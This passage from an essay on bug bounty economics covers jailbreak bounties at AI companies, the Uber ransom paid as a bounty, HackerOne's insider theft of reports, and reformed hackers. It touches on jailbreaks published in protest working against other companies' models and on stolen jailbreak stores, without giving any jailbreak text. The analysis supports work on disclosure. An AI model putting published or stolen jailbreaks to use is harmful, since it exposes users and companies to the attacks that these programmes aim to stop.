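A finder who would never deal with criminals may still prefer publishing a flaw to reporting it. In the formula for a finder's choice, reporting is worth aB + R, where a is the chance of acceptance, B is the reward and R is the value of the credit. As an invented example, suppose this finder has an 80% chance of acceptance and values the credit at $3,000. He values the attention from publishing and the satisfaction of embarrassing the company at $4,000 in total. With a $10,000 reward, reporting is worth $11,000, so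 he reports. If the company cuts the reward to $1,000, reporting is worth $3,800, so he publishes. A company could therefore lose a report without any criminal outbidding it.

Naceri blamed a change in Microsoft's rewards, so the failure in his case was about pay and probably also trust. His explanation could be self-serving, because he wanted Microsoft to pay more. But it is more credible than a survey answer, because he gave up whatever Microsoft would have paid and any money he could have made by selling the flaw.

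Companies can recover from such a dispute. Ben Dayan writes that Yahoo was ridiculed in 2013 for rewarding researchers with $12.50 in merchandise, but later built a well-regarded bounty. AI companies that change their rewards could limit the damage by honouring the old rate for work already under way. OpenAI did something similar when it applied its higher 2026 rates to reports it had not yet paid for.

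A jailbreak published in protest could also harm companies that were not involved in the dispute, because the same text may work on their models.

### A ransom disguised as a bounty

In 2016 two intruders stole data on about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 and treated the payment as a bug bounty, which helped it keep the breach secret. US prosecutors charged Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time of the payment, in 2020, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

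Uber's payment did not divert the intruders from crime, because they had already taken the data. When they pleaded guilty in 2019, they also admitted trying to extort money from Lynda.com, an online training company.

The finder's behaviour is a better way to tell a bounty from a ransom than the amount of money, since OpenAI now offers up to $100,000 for an honest report. The Uber intruders took far more data than they needed to prove a flaw and then demanded money. A researcher who did either would lose the protection of a safe harbour like Anthropic's. A company that quietly makes exceptions to these rules gives the next finder a reason to steal data before getting in touch.

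The law did not deter the intruders, and Uber's secrecy delayed the legal response. Prompt disclosure would have warned the people whose data they had taken and might have led to an earlier arrest. An AI company could also be tempted to keep the theft secret if someone stole users' conversations and offered to delete them for a "reward".

### Stolen reports

A bounty platform also has to protect the reports it receives. In July 2022 HackerOne disclosed that one of its employees had read researchers' reports and reported the same flaws to the affected companies under another name, collecting several rewards. HackerOne discovered this after a customer questioned a suspicious message, and it dismissed the employee.

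The researchers had done what the bounty program required, but someone inside the platform betrayed their trust. The thief at least sent the flaws to companies that could fix them. Someone selling to attackers could have done far more harm with the same access, because a platform's records contain many serious, unrepaired flaws.

A store of working jailbreaks would be just as attractive, and easier to steal because each may be only a few lines of text. Platforms can reduce the risk by limiting which reports each employee can open and recording who opens them. FLARE-AI avoids part of the problem by not keeping a central copy, but every company that receives a report still has to protect its own copy.

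### From crime to lawful research

Tommy DeVoss, an American who had been to prison for hacking, later took up bug bounties. In 2019 HackerOne named him among the first six people to earn more than $1 million through its platform. His case shows that a convicted hacker can make a good living by reporting vulnerabilities legally.

Bug bounty programmes gave DeVoss targets he could test legally and paid him for what he found. But he had also been in prison and grown older, and either could have changed his behaviour without a bounty. He might have had more trouble joining an AI jailbreak programme, because Anthropic and OpenAI select participants partly on their record or judgement.

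Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, moved from crime to security work without a bounty. As a young man he wrote malicious software that other people used to steal banking details. He then began to publish analyses of such software, and a security company noticed them and hired him. In May 2017 he stopped the spread of WannaCry, an attack that had locked computers around the world. The FBI arrested him three months later for his earlier crimes. He pleaded guilty in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to time served.

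Recognition and a salary seem to have drawn Hutchins from crime into legitimate work, as a bounty is supposed to do, but prosecution for his past offences nearly reversed this. A safe harbour would not have helped him, because it protects only research done under a company's rules. Other former offenders may hesitate to give their real names to collect a reward because they also fear prosecution. Companies cannot offer them immunity, but they could accept anonymous reports and let finders donate the reward to charity.

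### Why single cases cannot give a rate

Cases become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Suppose 100 people find serious flaws and are tempted to sell them. In the first scenario, 70 report their flaws, 20 sell them secretly and ten publish them in anger. In the second, 20 report, 70 sell and ten publish. News readers would see the same ten protests in both scenarios, although the bounties diverted 70 people in the first and at most 20 in the second. Even the companies could not tell the two scenarios apart, because a report from someone who was tempted to sell looks the same as any other.

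Success stories are just as selective. One of HackerOne's first six millionaires had been to prison for hacking, but HackerOne chose the six by their earnings, so that proportion can't be applied to bounty hunters in general. Nobody counted the former offenders who tried bounties, earned nothing and went back to crime.

The Fable 5 case is unusual among AI incidents because a major investor found the weakness and the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. If a student had reported the same weakness in another company's model, the company might have fixed it quietly or never replied.

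To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a group before knowing how its members would behave. For example, a company that cuts its rewards could follow everyone with an open report on that day and count how many later withdraw it, publish the flaw or stop reporting. The company would still miss secret sales, but it could learn how often a pay cut leads to a protest like Naceri's.
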